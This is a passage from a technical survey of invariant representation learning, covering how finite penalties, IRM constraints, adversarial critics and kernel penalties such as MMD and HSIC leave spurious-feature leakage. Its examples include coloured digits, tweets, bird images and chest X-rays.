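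The same imbalance makes the leakage look small. The average accuracy in training is 76.5%, close to the common group's 77.5% and far from the rare group's 67.5%. The divergence K is 0.0003 nats for the common group and 0.0209 nats for the rare group. Even after weighting by frequency, the rare group accounts for 89% of the leakage, though it contains only a tenth of the images. Weighting the same divergences by the group frequencies in the reversed data would give 0.019 nats, eight times the training value.

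A stronger training association makes the problem worse. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 99% of training images and 1% of reversed ones. With q still at 0.1, accuracy under reversal is 67.6%, slightly lower than before, but the leakage is only 0.00026 nats, a ninth of its earlier value. If colour always agreed with the label in training, even a predictor that used only colour would have zero conditional leakage.

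*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses this extreme case, in which two of the four combinations of label and nuisance never occur in training. In its model, which assumes normally distributed features, the worst group's error rises as the classifier's weights align with the spurious direction and falls as they align with the stable one. When the classifier uses the spurious feature in the direction that training rewards, the missing combinations have the highest error.

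Reweighting the data so that label and nuisance are unrelated gives the rare group more influence on the penalty. The predictor with q = 0.1 still behaves the same on each group, but its leakage rises to 0.0063 nats, 2.7 times its value in the original data.

### From mutual information to group disparity

Fairness researchers need a similar bound for marginal independence, because they often release a representation without knowing which classifiers others will train on it. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, supply one. Let Δ be the difference between two groups in how often a classifier predicts 1, and let π be the share of cases in one of the groups. They prove that

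I(R; Z) ≥ g(π, Δ),

where g increases strictly with Δ. A limit on the information therefore limits the disparity of every classifier that uses only R. Earlier work had justified penalizing I(R; Z) by noting that processing R can't add information about Z. Gupta and colleagues point out that this alone says nothing about the size of Δ.

Their g is a complicated expression, but keeping only its leading term gives

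Δ ≤ √(2 · I(R; Z) / (π(1 − π))).

For two equal groups and 0.01 nats of leakage, the limit on the disparity Δ is 28 percentage points. A small change to the proof halves this to 14 points. The proof bounds Δ by the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' distributions of R, but half that sum is enough, because if one distribution has more probability than the other in some places, it must have equally less elsewhere. To guarantee a disparity of at most 5 points with the sharper limit, the leakage must stay below 0.00125 nats for equal groups, and below 0.00024 nats if one group makes up 5% of the cases.

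The same argument applies within each label, where it limits the accuracy gap between the two colours. At q = 0.1 in the digit task, the gap can be at most 11.4 points, and the actual gap is 10.

### Why a finite penalty weight leaves leakage

The same mathematics that hides small violations also makes them worthwhile for a model in training. Let Y and Z be normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation ρ, where ρ is positive. Let the representation be

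R = Y + εZ + noise,

where the noise is independent of both and has variance σ². The model chooses ε, the amount of nuisance to mix in, so as to maximize I(Y; R) − λ · I(R; Z | Y). This is the penalized objective from before, because lowering the log loss is the same as raising I(Y; R).

For normal variables, both terms have exact formulas:

I(Y; R) = ½ ln[(1 + 2ρε + ε² + σ²) / (σ² + (1 − ρ²)ε²)],

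I(R; Z | Y) = ½ ln[1 + (1 − ρ²)ε²/σ²].

Near ε = 0, the gain in I(Y; R) is about ρε/(1 + σ²), which is first order in ε. The leakage is about (1 − ρ²)ε²/(2σ²), which is second order. For small enough ε, the gain therefore exceeds the penalty however large λ is. Setting the slope of the gain equal to λ times the slope of the leakage gives the best choice when λ is large:

ε ≈ ρσ² / (λ(1 − ρ²)(1 + σ²)).

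Raising λ shrinks ε in proportion to 1/λ and the leakage in proportion to 1/λ². For example, suppose ρ = 0.8 and σ² = 1, and the best linear predictor of Y from R is fitted in training. At λ = 10, the exact optimum is ε = 0.105, with a leakage of 0.0020 nats. If the correlation then flips to −0.8, the mean squared error is 0.545, compared with 0.5 for a representation without the nuisance. At λ = 100, the leakage is about 90 times smaller, but the error above 0.5 is only about 10 times smaller.

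The digit task behaves the same way when the model mixes the two rules. With λ = 2, the best q is about 0.21, and accuracy under reversal is about 61%. With λ = 10, the best q is about 0.036, and accuracy is 72.7%. If the model instead keeps a blurred copy of the colour in a separate coordinate, both the gain and the leakage are second order. For a very faint copy, the penalty outweighs the gain once λ exceeds about 1.3. A designer who checked only for separate copies might therefore conclude that λ = 2 was enough.

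If ρ is zero, the best ε is zero for any λ, which helps explain why λ = 1 was enough for Puli and colleagues once they had broken the association. Their method still depends on breaking the association accurately. In the version that trained on newly generated digit images, the model scored 80% on held-out generated images. If those images had matched the intended distribution, the highest possible score would have been 75%, so the generator must have changed something else. On the real reversed data, this version did worse than reweighting.

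### Invariant risk minimization close to its constraint

Invariant risk minimization, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, is the best-studied case of a softened constraint. Its training environments are datasets with different associations between label and nuisance, and its ideal condition is that the average label for each value of R is the same in all of them. In the practical version, training minimizes

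Σ [L_e + λ · (slope of L_e)²],

with the sum over environments e. L_e is the loss in environment e, and its slope measures how quickly the loss would change if the model's output were scaled up or down. If the predictor is already the best in an environment, the slope there is zero.

A zero slope is a weaker condition than the ideal one because errors can cancel. Kamath and colleagues found the practical version to be worse than ordinary training in a two-bit example where shape is a better indicator of the label than colour. The faulty predictor outputs 0.956 when both bits indicate +1 and 0.294 when only shape does. In the environment where colour is wrong 20% of the time, the average labels for these two cases are 0.946 and 0.385. The first output is therefore slightly too high and the second too low, and their effects on the slope cancel exactly. They also cancel in the other environment,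 where the average labels are 0.929 and 0.5.

Raising λ makes this worse. Changing the colour while keeping the shape at +1 moves the output by 0.49 after ordinary training and by 0.66 when the slopes are exactly zero. Kamath and colleagues found that the solution moves smoothly from the first case to the second as λ increases. Adding more environments in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time doesn't change the result. In their experiments with neural networks on coloured digits, the penalized and ordinary models had about the same test loss, so the penalty didn't help, but it did less harm than the exact solution predicts.

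Requiring exactly zero violation is also impractical with finite data, so the constraint needs some slack. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the method works and changed the error rates of shape and colour by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. After this change, the only predictor that met the constraint exactly was one that always outputs zero.

The penalty gives less protection when the environments are more alike. In a linear construction from *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, a large enough λ rules out every direction more than a chosen distance from the stable one. The covariance between the label and a candidate direction differs across environments in proportion to both the direction's weight on the spurious feature and the difference between the environments, so λ has to be large if either is small. *Robust Invariant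 Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that when the environments are very similar, a representation built on spurious features can meet a slightly relaxed constraint just by having a low training loss. The representation's penalty can be small in every training environment but large on the test data.

The number of environments also matters. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies normally distributed features, some stable and d of them spurious. In environment e, the spurious features have mean μ_e for label +1 and −μ_e for label −1. With linear models and no more than d environments, some combination of the spurious features generally has the same best coefficient in every environment. Using that combination incurs no penalty and lowers the training loss. In a simulation with six spurious features, the penalized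 model did no better than ordinary training until there were about seven environments. The outcome was also unstable, and training often collapsed to the ordinary solution unless the researchers carefully tuned λ and the learning rate.

### A predictor that fails only far from the training data

With non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that even many environments may not help. They construct a predictor that is nearly optimal under the penalty but fails on distant test data:

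1. Draw a ball around each training mean μ_e and each mirror image −μ_e, in the space of the spurious features. If these features have variance 1, a typical training point lies at a distance of about √d from its mean. Give each ball a radius of √(c·d), with c greater than 1, so that it covers nearly all the points from its environment.
2. Inside the balls, let R contain only the stable features. Outside them, let R contain the spurious features as well.
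3. Put on top of R the final predictor that ordinary training would choose.

The share of training points outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d · min(c − 1, (c − 1)²)/8).

For d = 100 and c = 2, the fraction p of points that lie outside is less than four in a million. Only these points contribute to the slope, and the penalty squares the slope, so the penalty is of order p². The benefit of using spurious features on these points is of order p. As in the Gaussian example, the benefit therefore outweighs the penalty unless λ is enormous, so the construction can beat the truly invariant predictor. The number of samples needed to tell the two apart grows exponentially with d.

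Suppose the test environment's mean is at least (√c + δ)·√d away from every training mean and its mirror image. With five training environments and δ = 3, fewer than 0.03% of test points fall inside the balls. On the rest, the predictor behaves like one trained without any penalty. If the spurious features are also strong enough and point towards the wrong label, the predictor misclassifies at least about 97% of test points.

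The theorem shows that the penalty permits such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them.

The mirror images add a further limit. Test data that merely reversed one training environment would land inside the existing balls, where the predictor uses only stable features. The predictor fails on inputs of a kind that was almost absent from training, and a new association between familiar inputs and labels isn't enough to make it fail.

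### When only the association changes

The family of distributions from the digit task limits how unfamiliar the inputs can become. The probability of any combination of label, nuisance and input changes by the factor p_D(z | y)/p(z | y), which is at most 0.9/0.1 = 9 under reversal. A region with 1% of the training data can therefore have at most 9% of the test data. A model that misused colour only in that region would lose at most 9 points of accuracy compared with one that never used it. For a region as small as the one constructed above, the loss would be negligible.

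The digit task stays below this limit. Relying on colour can do the most damage on images where colour conflicts with shape, which make up 30% of the training images and 70% of the reversed ones. A region of these images that holds 1% of the training data holds 2.3% of the reversed data, and following colour there lowers accuracy on the reversed data by 2.2 points.

Leakage spread thinly over all images can be harder to detect than leakage concentrated in a recognizable group. Suppose the predictor with q = 0.1 also recorded in R which images it had classified by colour. Its predictions and accuracy would be the same, but the leakage would be 0.0325 nats, a tenth of the maximum and 14 times as much as before. Without that record, errors in the digit's shape partly hide the colour. If the test inputs resemble the training inputs, a small total leakage is therefore most dangerous when it is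 spread across many inputs, but leakage confined to a rare region may be worse if the test inputs can be new.

The factor of 9 would be larger if the rare pairings were rarer in training. If colour agreed with the label in 99.9% of training images and 0.1% of test images, the factor would be 999, and a region containing 0.1% of the training data could contain almost all of the test data.

### When small leakage is harmless

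Leakage does no harm if the association stays close to what it was in training. For any q above zero, the mixed predictor is more accurate than one that uses only shape as long as colour agrees with the label in more than 75% of cases. At q = 0.1, a drop in agreement from 90% to 80% would lower its accuracy from 76.5% to 75.5%, still above the 75% for shape alone.

Leakage also does not reduce accuracy when it is too weak to change the model's predictions. In Kamath and colleagues' example with the better shape indicator, the invariant, ordinary and faulty predictors all make the same binary predictions. Colour affects only confidence, so the predictors have the same accuracy under reversal but different losses. With more than two labels, the nuisance might also affect only which wrong answer the model gives.

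For some models, a small violation guarantees a small error. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies linear and polynomial models with a slack s in the invariance constraint. If the environments differ enough, the learned coefficients lie within a distance of order √s of the ideal ones, and the number of samples needed grows as 1/s². Halving this distance therefore requires a quarter of the slack and 16 times as much data. These models cannot use different rules inside and outside the balls described by Rosenfeld and colleagues, because the same coefficients apply to every input. However, a polynomial of degree k in n input variables needs on the order of nᵏ environments.

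The measured size of a violation can correlate closely with the loss of accuracy on shifted data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) reports on models trained with invariant risk minimization or a related method, using penalty weights from 0 to 1000. The information that the environment gives about the label once the prediction is known had a correlation of about −0.99 with accuracy on shifted data. The violations covered a wide range, though, so this correlation doesn't establish how steeply accuracy falls when the violation is near zero.

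Without such special structure, the Pinsker bound gives the safest threshold. To guarantee a drop of at most one point in the digit task, I(R; Z | Y) must stay below about 0.00002 nats, or 0.007% of the maximum. This is hard to achieve with a penalty that must estimate the leakage from samples.

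## Critics and adversaries that underestimate the dependence

Adversarial methods estimate leakage with a critic, and the estimate tends to be too low. Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop trains the critic to predict Z from R while the encoder, which computes R, stays fixed. The outer loop keeps the critic fixed and trains the encoder to make the label predictions better and the critic's predictions worse. If the target is label-conditional independence, the critic also needs the label as an input. Otherwise, the penalty targets marginal independence.

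Gradient reversal, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced in 2015, merges the two loops. It puts a layer between the encoder and the critic that passes R forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients by −λ during backpropagation. A single update then adjusts the critic's weights to lower the critic's loss and the encoder's weights to raise it.

A critic can also learn to tell real combinations of variables from shuffled ones. Puli and colleagues use this version, which works even when Z is as complicated as the border of an image. Half of the critic's examples are real triples (y, r, z), and in the other half z comes from a different, randomly chosen case. The critic outputs the probability D that a triple is real. For an ideal critic,

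D / (1 − D) = p(y, r, z) / [p(y, r) · p(z)].

The average logarithm of this density ratio over the real triples is the mutual information between the pair (Y, R) and Z.

### The gap between the estimate and the leakage

Suppose that a critic sees R and the label and outputs a probability c(z | r, y) for each value of the nuisance. Its log loss gives an estimate of the conditional leakage:

Î = H(Z | Y) − E[−log c(z | r, y)].

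The true leakage has the same form, with the true probability p(z | r, y) in place of c. Subtracting one from the other gives

When a critic c(z | r, y) predicts the nuisance Z from the representation R and the label Y, the resulting estimate Î of the conditional mutual information falls below the true value by the expected KL divergence between the true conditional distribution and the critic's:

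I(R; Z | Y) − Î = E[log (p(z | r, y) / c(z | r, y))] = E[KL(p(z | r, y) ‖ c(z | r, y))].

Î falls below the true dependence by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the critic's. This divergence is never negative, so Î is a lower bound. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives this result for marginal independence, and the same argument holds when conditioning on the label.

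The encoder can therefore lower the penalty either by removing information about Z or by storing it in a form that the critic detects poorly. In the earlier example of a coin flip and a coordinate that records whether the coin matches the colour, the best logistic-regression critic gives both coordinates zero weight, so its estimate of the dependence is zero.

Small leakages are also easy to miss because they barely change the critic's loss. In the digit task, the predictor that follows colour on a tenth of the images leaks 0.0023 nats. A critic given only the label has a loss of 0.325 nats, and a perfect critic would reduce that loss by less than 1%.

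The estimated dependence can even be negative. A critic that is confidently wrong has a higher loss than one that guesses, so the encoder is rewarded for misleading it, even though Z can be recovered by reversing the critic's answers. Some methods avoid this by rewarding the encoder when the critic is uncertain rather than wrong. They can still underestimate the dependence, because a critic can be uncertain about something that R reveals.

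The density-ratio estimate is a lower bound on the dependence only if the critic's ratio averages to 1 over the shuffled triples, as the true ratio does. Otherwise, it can be too high or too low. Subtracting the logarithm of that average restores the lower bound.

### Upper bounds, sample size and capacity

A penalty based on an upper bound would be safer, because lowering the bound far enough forces the leakage down too. Upper bounds usually require an encoder that adds randomness in a known way, so that p(r | x) can be computed. For any reference distribution m(r),

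I(R; Z) ≤ I(R; X) ≤ E[KL(p(r | x) ‖ m(r))].

This bound is usually far too high because it includes all the information R retains about the input, even what predicts the label. Gupta and colleagues reduce it by subtracting an estimate of I(R; X | Z), the information R retains about the input once the nuisance is known. The result remains an upper bound only if the estimate is a lower bound on I(R; X | Z).

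Low capacity has opposite effects on the two kinds of bound. A weak critic makes a lower bound too low, which lets leakage through, whereas a crude reference distribution makes an upper bound too high, so the encoder discards useful information and accuracy falls.

Sampling error affects even the simplest estimates of leakage. When the prediction, nuisance and label are all binary and the true leakage is zero, an estimate made by counting cases in n examples averages about 1/n nats. With 50,000 examples, that is about 0.00002 nats, as large as the threshold that guarantees a loss of at most one point in the digit task. In a batch of 300 images, it is about 0.0033 nats, more than the leakage of the predictor that follows colour on a tenth of the images.

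The sign of a trained critic's error depends on the data used to score it. Suppose a logistic-regression critic takes 64 inputs unrelated to Z and is trained on 10,000 examples. By a standard approximation, its estimate is about 0.0032 nats too high on those examples and about 0.0032 nats too low on new ones. Adding parameters to the critic can reduce the gap in the lower bound, but it also increases this error.

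The upper bound of Gupta and colleagues has a different limitation. They estimate I(R; X | Z) by matching each representation to its own input among K candidates, and this estimate can't exceed ln K, which is 5.7 nats for 300 candidates. If R holds 8 nats of information about the input, the bound on leakage can't fall below 2.3 nats, even when R contains no information about Z.

### A critic at chance and a probe that wasn't

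The best-known demonstration of the gap is Elazar and Goldberg's (2018) *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained small recurrent networks on about 160,000 tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji, and another was to predict whether it mentioned another user. The nuisance was the author's race, gender or age, with dialect standing in for race. All the data were balanced so that the label didn't help predict the nuisance and guessing was right 50% of the time.

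During training with gradient reversal, the critic's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a probe with the critic's architecture on the same tweets.

| Task | Nuisance | Probe accuracy, no critic in training | Probe accuracy, critic in training | Task accuracy, without and with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
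| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

In the first row, the critic's own accuracy was 49.0%. The probe is a classifier that uses only R, and even at 56% accuracy, the rates at which it gives a particular answer differ by 12 percentage points between the two groups. In the second row, they differ by 26 points. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe for the first row reached 59.7% accuracy.

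Capacity can't explain the difference, since the critic and the probe had the same architecture. Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether the encoder had removed the nuisance only from the training tweets, but probes recovered race, gender and age from those tweets too, with accuracies of 58% to 64%. Rare words were part of the problem. Tweets that nearly every probe classified the same way contained rarer words than tweets that split the probes evenly, perhaps because training had adjusted the encoder's handling of rare words too few times.

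Another possible cause is that the critic learns from an encoder that keeps changing. Let Z be +1 or −1, let R = s·Z, and let the critic give Z = +1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wR)). The critic guesses correctly when s and w have the same sign. With gradient reversal at λ = 1 and very small steps, w changes at a rate of k·s and s at a rate of −k·w, with the same positive k in both. This keeps s² + w² constant, so the point (s, w) moves around a circle. If the circle is small, the critic is right about half the time. But R determines Z whenever s is nonzero, and a probe trained on the frozen encoder only has to learn the sign of s. The critic's accuracy in the tweet experiments fluctuated around 50%, which is consistent with such a cycle but doesn't establish it.

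### Later studies

Chen and colleagues found larger gaps between training critics and fresh classifiers when they tested six adversarial methods for removing the wearer's gender and identity from motion-sensor recordings while keeping the activity recognizable. They scaled accuracy so that 0% matches guessing and 100% matches a classifier trained on the original recordings. On gender, the critics from training scored between 0% and 18%, while fresh classifiers scored between 56% and 66%. On identity, the ranges were 0% to 7% and 31% to 50%. The critics underestimated the remaining information in all six methods, which included some designed to make the critic wrong, some designed to make it uncertain, and one that combines the two.

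*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for gene activity in mice. The model predicts a mouse's age, and the nuisances are the mouse's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the source study. Each training step updated the critic five times, the encoder twice and the age predictor once. The critic's loss rose and then levelled off, as hoped, but a logistic-regression probe still recovered the nuisances better than a probe trained on shuffled nuisance labels. Recovery mostly fell as the penalty weight rose, though not steadily.

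The probe was simpler than the critic, so a lack of capacity is again an unlikely explanation. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the tweets, because neither the critic nor the probe took the mouse's age into account. If the studies used mice of different ages, any representation that predicts age also helps identify which study a mouse came from. Paul and colleagues list a correlation between the nuisances and age as a possible cause. Some of the information the probe recovered may therefore be information that a good age predictor has to keep.

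The most favourable recent results for weak critics come from Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their method learns R together with a second representation meant to hold the nuisance. The critic is deliberately weak, usually a logistic regression, and reads a reconstruction of the input made from R instead of R itself. They found that this often works better because it makes the critic's signal less noisy. They also argue that raising a lower bound on the information raises the information itself. But a penalty has to lower the information, and a weaker critic gives a weaker guarantee that it does.

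In one of their experiments, two measures rank the same models very differently. The data are points on a rolled-up surface. The nuisance depends on which half of the roll a point lies in, with 30% of the nuisance labels flipped, so no classifier should predict it with more than 70% accuracy. One measure is a neural estimate of the mutual information between the two representations. The other is the gap between 70% and a classifier's accuracy on the reconstructed data. An older method had the lowest information estimate, 0.002, but was 30 points from the ideal accuracy. Two other methods had the highest estimates, 0.34 and 0.50, but were about 2 points away. The new method did well on both measures, with 0.005 and 1.1 points.

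The two measures estimate different quantities, so this isn't a clean disagreement between estimators of leakage. The information between two representations is also low when one of them contains almost no information, and Slavutsky and colleagues point out that the older method allows this. Still, a researcher who chose a model by the information estimate alone would have picked one of the two worst models on the other measure.

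### The algorithm of Puli and colleagues

Puli and colleagues combine a critic with reweighting. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the training data into five parts. For each part, train a model of p(y | z) on the other four, and give every example in the part the weight p(y) / p̂(y | z), where p̂ is the model's estimate.
2. Train the critic on weighted real and shuffled triples, for as many updates as one or two passes through the data require.
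3. Update the encoder and predictor once, to raise the weighted average of log p(y | r) − λ · log [D / (1 − D)].
4. Go back to step 2.

The split in step 1 prevents memorization. Without it, a large network could memorize the label of every training image from its border and estimate p̂(y | z) = 1 each time. If the labels were equally common, every weight would then be the same, and the weighting would not reduce the association.

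Overconfidence on new images causes the opposite problem. In the digit task, suppose the model estimates 95% when the true probability is 90%. The weights are then 0.53 for images whose colour agrees with the label and 10 for the others. Colour agrees with the label in only 32% of the weighted data, so a model can gain accuracy by using colour in reverse.

The penalty in step 3 estimates the dependence between Z and the pair (Y, R), which splits into two parts:

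I(Y, R; Z) = I(R; Z) + I(Y; Z | R).

The second part alone would make R uncorrelating. The first part keeps training from getting stuck at useless representations such as x₂ − x₁ in the Gaussian family. Raising λ gradually during training might also prevent this, but would require choosing a schedule.

This quantity also equals I(Y; Z) + I(R; Z | Y). Exact weights make I(Y; Z) zero, so the penalty is the conditional leakage of R in the weighted data. If the weights are inexact, I(Y; Z) is a constant that changing R cannot remove.

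Puli and colleagues tested the algorithm on four tasks, with λ = 1 throughout. The Gaussian task here is a variant with two labels. In the bird task, the model distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the type of bird in 90% of training images and 10% of test images. The nuisance is a strip around the edge of each image. The table gives accuracies with reweighting, and its reweighted column shows accuracy on held-out training data with the estimated weights.

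| Task | Ordinary training: held-out, reversed | Penalized: held-out | Penalized: reweighted | Penalized: reversed | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 84%, 39% | 71% | 66% | 58% | 62% |
| Coloured digits | 90%, 10% | 75% | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| Birds | 91%, 66% | 85% | 81% | 83% | 90% |
| Chest X-rays | 89%, 37% | 75% | 68% | 61% | none |

The kind of reference depends on the task. For the Gaussian task it is the best linear uncorrelating representation, and for the digits it is shape alone. For the birds it is a model trained on images in which background and bird are unrelated. Puli and colleagues couldn't build a reference for the X-rays because hospitals don't record all the factors that link scanners to diagnoses.

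### Where the shortfalls come from

There is no shortfall on the digits, but the critic may have contributed little to that result, since the weights alone might have been enough.

For the birds and X-rays, the gap between held-out and reversed accuracy roughly measures how much the model still relies on the nuisance. The bird classifier's held-out accuracy of 85% and reversed accuracy of 83% imply an accuracy of about 85.3% on images with the usual background and 82.8% on the others. A classifier with the same average but no difference between the two groups would score 84%, still 6 points below the reference. Leakage therefore explains only about 1 of the 7 points between the reversed accuracy and the reference. The standard error of the reversed accuracy is 2 points, so the true share could be somewhat larger.

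An incomplete nuisance doesn't seem to explain the rest. When Puli and colleagues doubled the width of the strip, accuracy stayed about the same, at 81%. The training procedure itself also lowers accuracy only slightly, since on data without a spurious association, and with a constant in place of the nuisance, it scored 88%, compared with 89% for ordinary training.

The weights are a more likely cause. Even exact weights would be as unequal here as in the digit task, reducing the effective sample size from 3,510 images to about 1,260. The estimated weights may also be slightly wrong, since the reweighted accuracy was 81%, and exact weights should put it halfway between the other two accuracies, at 84%.

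The X-ray classifier relies on the nuisance much more. By the same calculation, its accuracy is 77% for the usual pairing of hospital and diagnosis and 59% for the unusual one. Without that difference it would score 68%, so the remaining reliance lowers its accuracy by about 7 points. The reweighted accuracy is also 68%, so there is no sign of a problem with the weights here.

Part of this reliance probably comes from using the border as the nuisance, since it doesn't record every trace a scanner leaves. Ordinary training on X-rays with the border cut off scored 39% under reversal, almost as bad as the 37% for whole images, so the centre also shows which hospital an image came from.

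The other possible cause is the critic. It had two layers of 16 units and received the border only as a single number computed by another network. For the X-rays, Puli and colleagues also restarted it after every update of the predictor to prevent overfitting, so each new critic had only 20 updates to detect the dependence. They didn't train probes on the frozen representation, but two probes, one for the border and one for the hospital, could separate the causes. If the border could be recovered given the label, the critic missed some dependence or λ was too small. If only the hospital could be recovered, the border was an inadequate record of the hospital.

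Leakage left by a finite λ may account for most of the Gaussian shortfall. At λ = 5, accuracy on the Gaussian data rose from 58% to 61%, close to the reference of 62%, but the same change lowered accuracy on the birds from 83% to 76%. Both λ = 5 figures exclude a few runs in which training failed. Puli and colleagues recommend the largest λ that keeps training stable across random starts and the validation loss clearly better than guessing.

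### Stronger critics, restarts and noise

Elazar and Goldberg tried several ways of strengthening the critic. The table gives the probe's accuracy for the best setting of each method. Race was tested on the sentiment task, and gender and age on the mention task.

| Critic in training | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, standard size and weight | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| One, larger | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
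| One, with a larger λ | 57.3% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five together | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No remedy worked best for all three, and the best settings make the methods look better than they are. With one of the larger critics, a probe recovered age with 60.2% accuracy, more than with no critic. Some of the differences are probably due to chance, since halving λ also seemed to help with age, lowering the probe's accuracy to 54.8%.

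Stronger critics also made training less stable. With five critics, the sentiment model's accuracy didn't rise above chance until the sixth pass through the data, and with ten it never did. The sentiment model also failed to learn at λ = 5. On mentions, that setting gave the best result for age, but task accuracy fell from 72.5% to 69.0%. Restarting the critic at intervals, adding layers to it and randomly dropping parts of the representation brought no further improvement, and neither did combining the methods.

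Noise in the representation limits leakage regardless of the critic. If a coordinate has variance S and the encoder adds independent Gaussian noise of variance N, the coordinate can carry at most ½ ln(1 + S/N) nats about anything. But the noise has to be strong. The network of Paul and colleagues has an optional noise layer with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a coordinate of variance 1, that allows up to 3 nats, several times the 0.69 needed to record the mouse's sex. Lowering the limit to 0.01 nats would require noise with about 50 times the signal's variance, and the same limit would apply to information about the label.

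Chen and colleagues use randomness more selectively and do without a critic. Their method replaces each recording with another from a fixed collection, chosen at random with learned probabilities. To hide a speaker's gender, it favours replacements that men's and women's recordings share, while a separate term in the loss keeps the spoken digit the same. Since the method knows the replacement probabilities, it can compute an upper bound on the leakage:

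I(R; Z) ≤ log M − H(R | Z),

where R is the replacement and M is the size of the collection. Estimating H(R | Z) from a small batch makes the bound higher on average, so sampling error tends to make the penalty stricter.

On voice recordings, a fresh classifier scored 0% on gender with the substitution method, on the same scale as before. It scored between 69% and 89% with five of the six adversarial methods. The sixth reduced the score to 13% but lost most of the information about the digit. The substitution method kept the digit score at 96.5%, but the score for the speaker's identity, which the researchers also wanted to preserve, fell to 50%, compared with 68% to 81% for the first five adversarial methods. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a speaker's identity reveals their gender. The 0% is only a lower bound on how much gender information a classifier could recover, because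 it comes from one trained classifier. Showing that no classifier could do better would require an upper bound close to zero.

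## Kernel and distance penalties, and the difficulty of conditioning on a continuous label

Kernel and distance penalties replace the critic with a fixed formula that compares the examples in a batch. This avoids the risk of undertraining the critic, and the encoder and critic can no longer cycle during training. But the formula still estimates dependence from a limited number of examples, and the estimate can be close to zero even when the true dependence isn't.

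### Maximum mean discrepancy and the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are. The most common is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / (2h²)),

which equals 1 when a = b and approaches 0 when the distance between them is much larger than the bandwidth h. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two distributions P and Q through average similarities:

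MMD(P, Q) = E[k(A, A′)] + E[k(B, B′)] − 2 · E[k(A, B)],

where A and A′ are independent draws from P, and B and B′ are independent draws from Q. (Some authors use the name for the square root of this quantity.) If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel the converse also holds, so the MMD is zero only if P and Q are the same.

For a nuisance with two values and a label with few values, Goldstein, Puli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Invariant Representations with Missing Data*, write the label-conditional penalty of Veitch and colleagues as

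Σ MMD(p(r | Z = 1, Y = y), p(r | Z = 0, Y = y)),

with the sum over labels y. It is zero exactly when R ⟂ Z | Y. A batch of n examples requires at most about n² similarities, which is cheap for batches of a few thousand.

The formula simplifies in the digit task if R is the binary prediction. When the predictor follows colour on a fraction q of images, the two colours' prediction rates within each label differ by q, and the MMD for that label is 2 · (1 − k(0, 1)) · q². With h = 1 this is 0.79q². Like mutual information, the MMD is second order in q, so a finite λ again leaves some leakage.

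When the nuisance takes many values, there are no longer two groups to compare. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, is the MMD between the actual joint distribution of R and Z and the product p(r) · p(z) that they would have if they were independent. For a batch, the steps are:

1. Compute the similarity between every pair of representations, and between every pair of nuisance values. This gives two n × n tables, K_R and K_Z.
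2. Centre each table by subtracting its row and column means and adding back its overall mean.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and average the products.

With Gaussian kernels, the population HSIC is zero exactly when R and Z are independent. If the label has few values, computing HSIC separately for each value gives the conditional version.

### How a real dependence can look like zero

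The guarantee about zero holds for any bandwidth, but the size of the MMD depends heavily on the bandwidth chosen. Suppose that, among images with the same label, R is normally distributed with mean 0 for both colours, with variance 1 for red images and 4 for green ones.

| Bandwidth h | MMD |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0017 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.0006 |

With a large bandwidth, the MMD is approximately the squared difference in means divided by h², which is zero here because the means are equal. With a very small bandwidth, hardly any two examples count as similar. Fifteen green images form 105 pairs, and when h = 0.01, on average fewer than one of those pairs lies within two bandwidths (0.02).

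If the bandwidth h is fixed, the encoder can lower the penalty just by shrinking R. Dividing R by 10 has the same effect on the penalty as multiplying h by 10, which in this example would lower it more than 150-fold. The final predictor could then multiply its weights by 10 and make the same predictions. Setting h in proportion to the typical distance between representations in the batch prevents this.

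Rare combinations of label and nuisance cause a different problem, which is that they make the estimated penalty noisy. A batch of 300 digit images has about 150 with each label, of which about 15 have the unusual colour. The predictor with q = 0.1 is 77.5% accurate on the usual colour and 67.5% accurate on the other, a gap of 10 points. When the gap is measured on 135 and 15 images, its standard error is 12.6 points. An unbiased estimate of the MMD is negative in roughly 55% of such batches. Shrinking the standard error to a third of the gap would take a batch of about 4,300 images. Goldstein and colleagues used batches of 1,500 and 4,000 in their experiments with images and hospital records, and they note that strong correlation between label and nuisance makes the estimate noisy even when every nuisance value is known.

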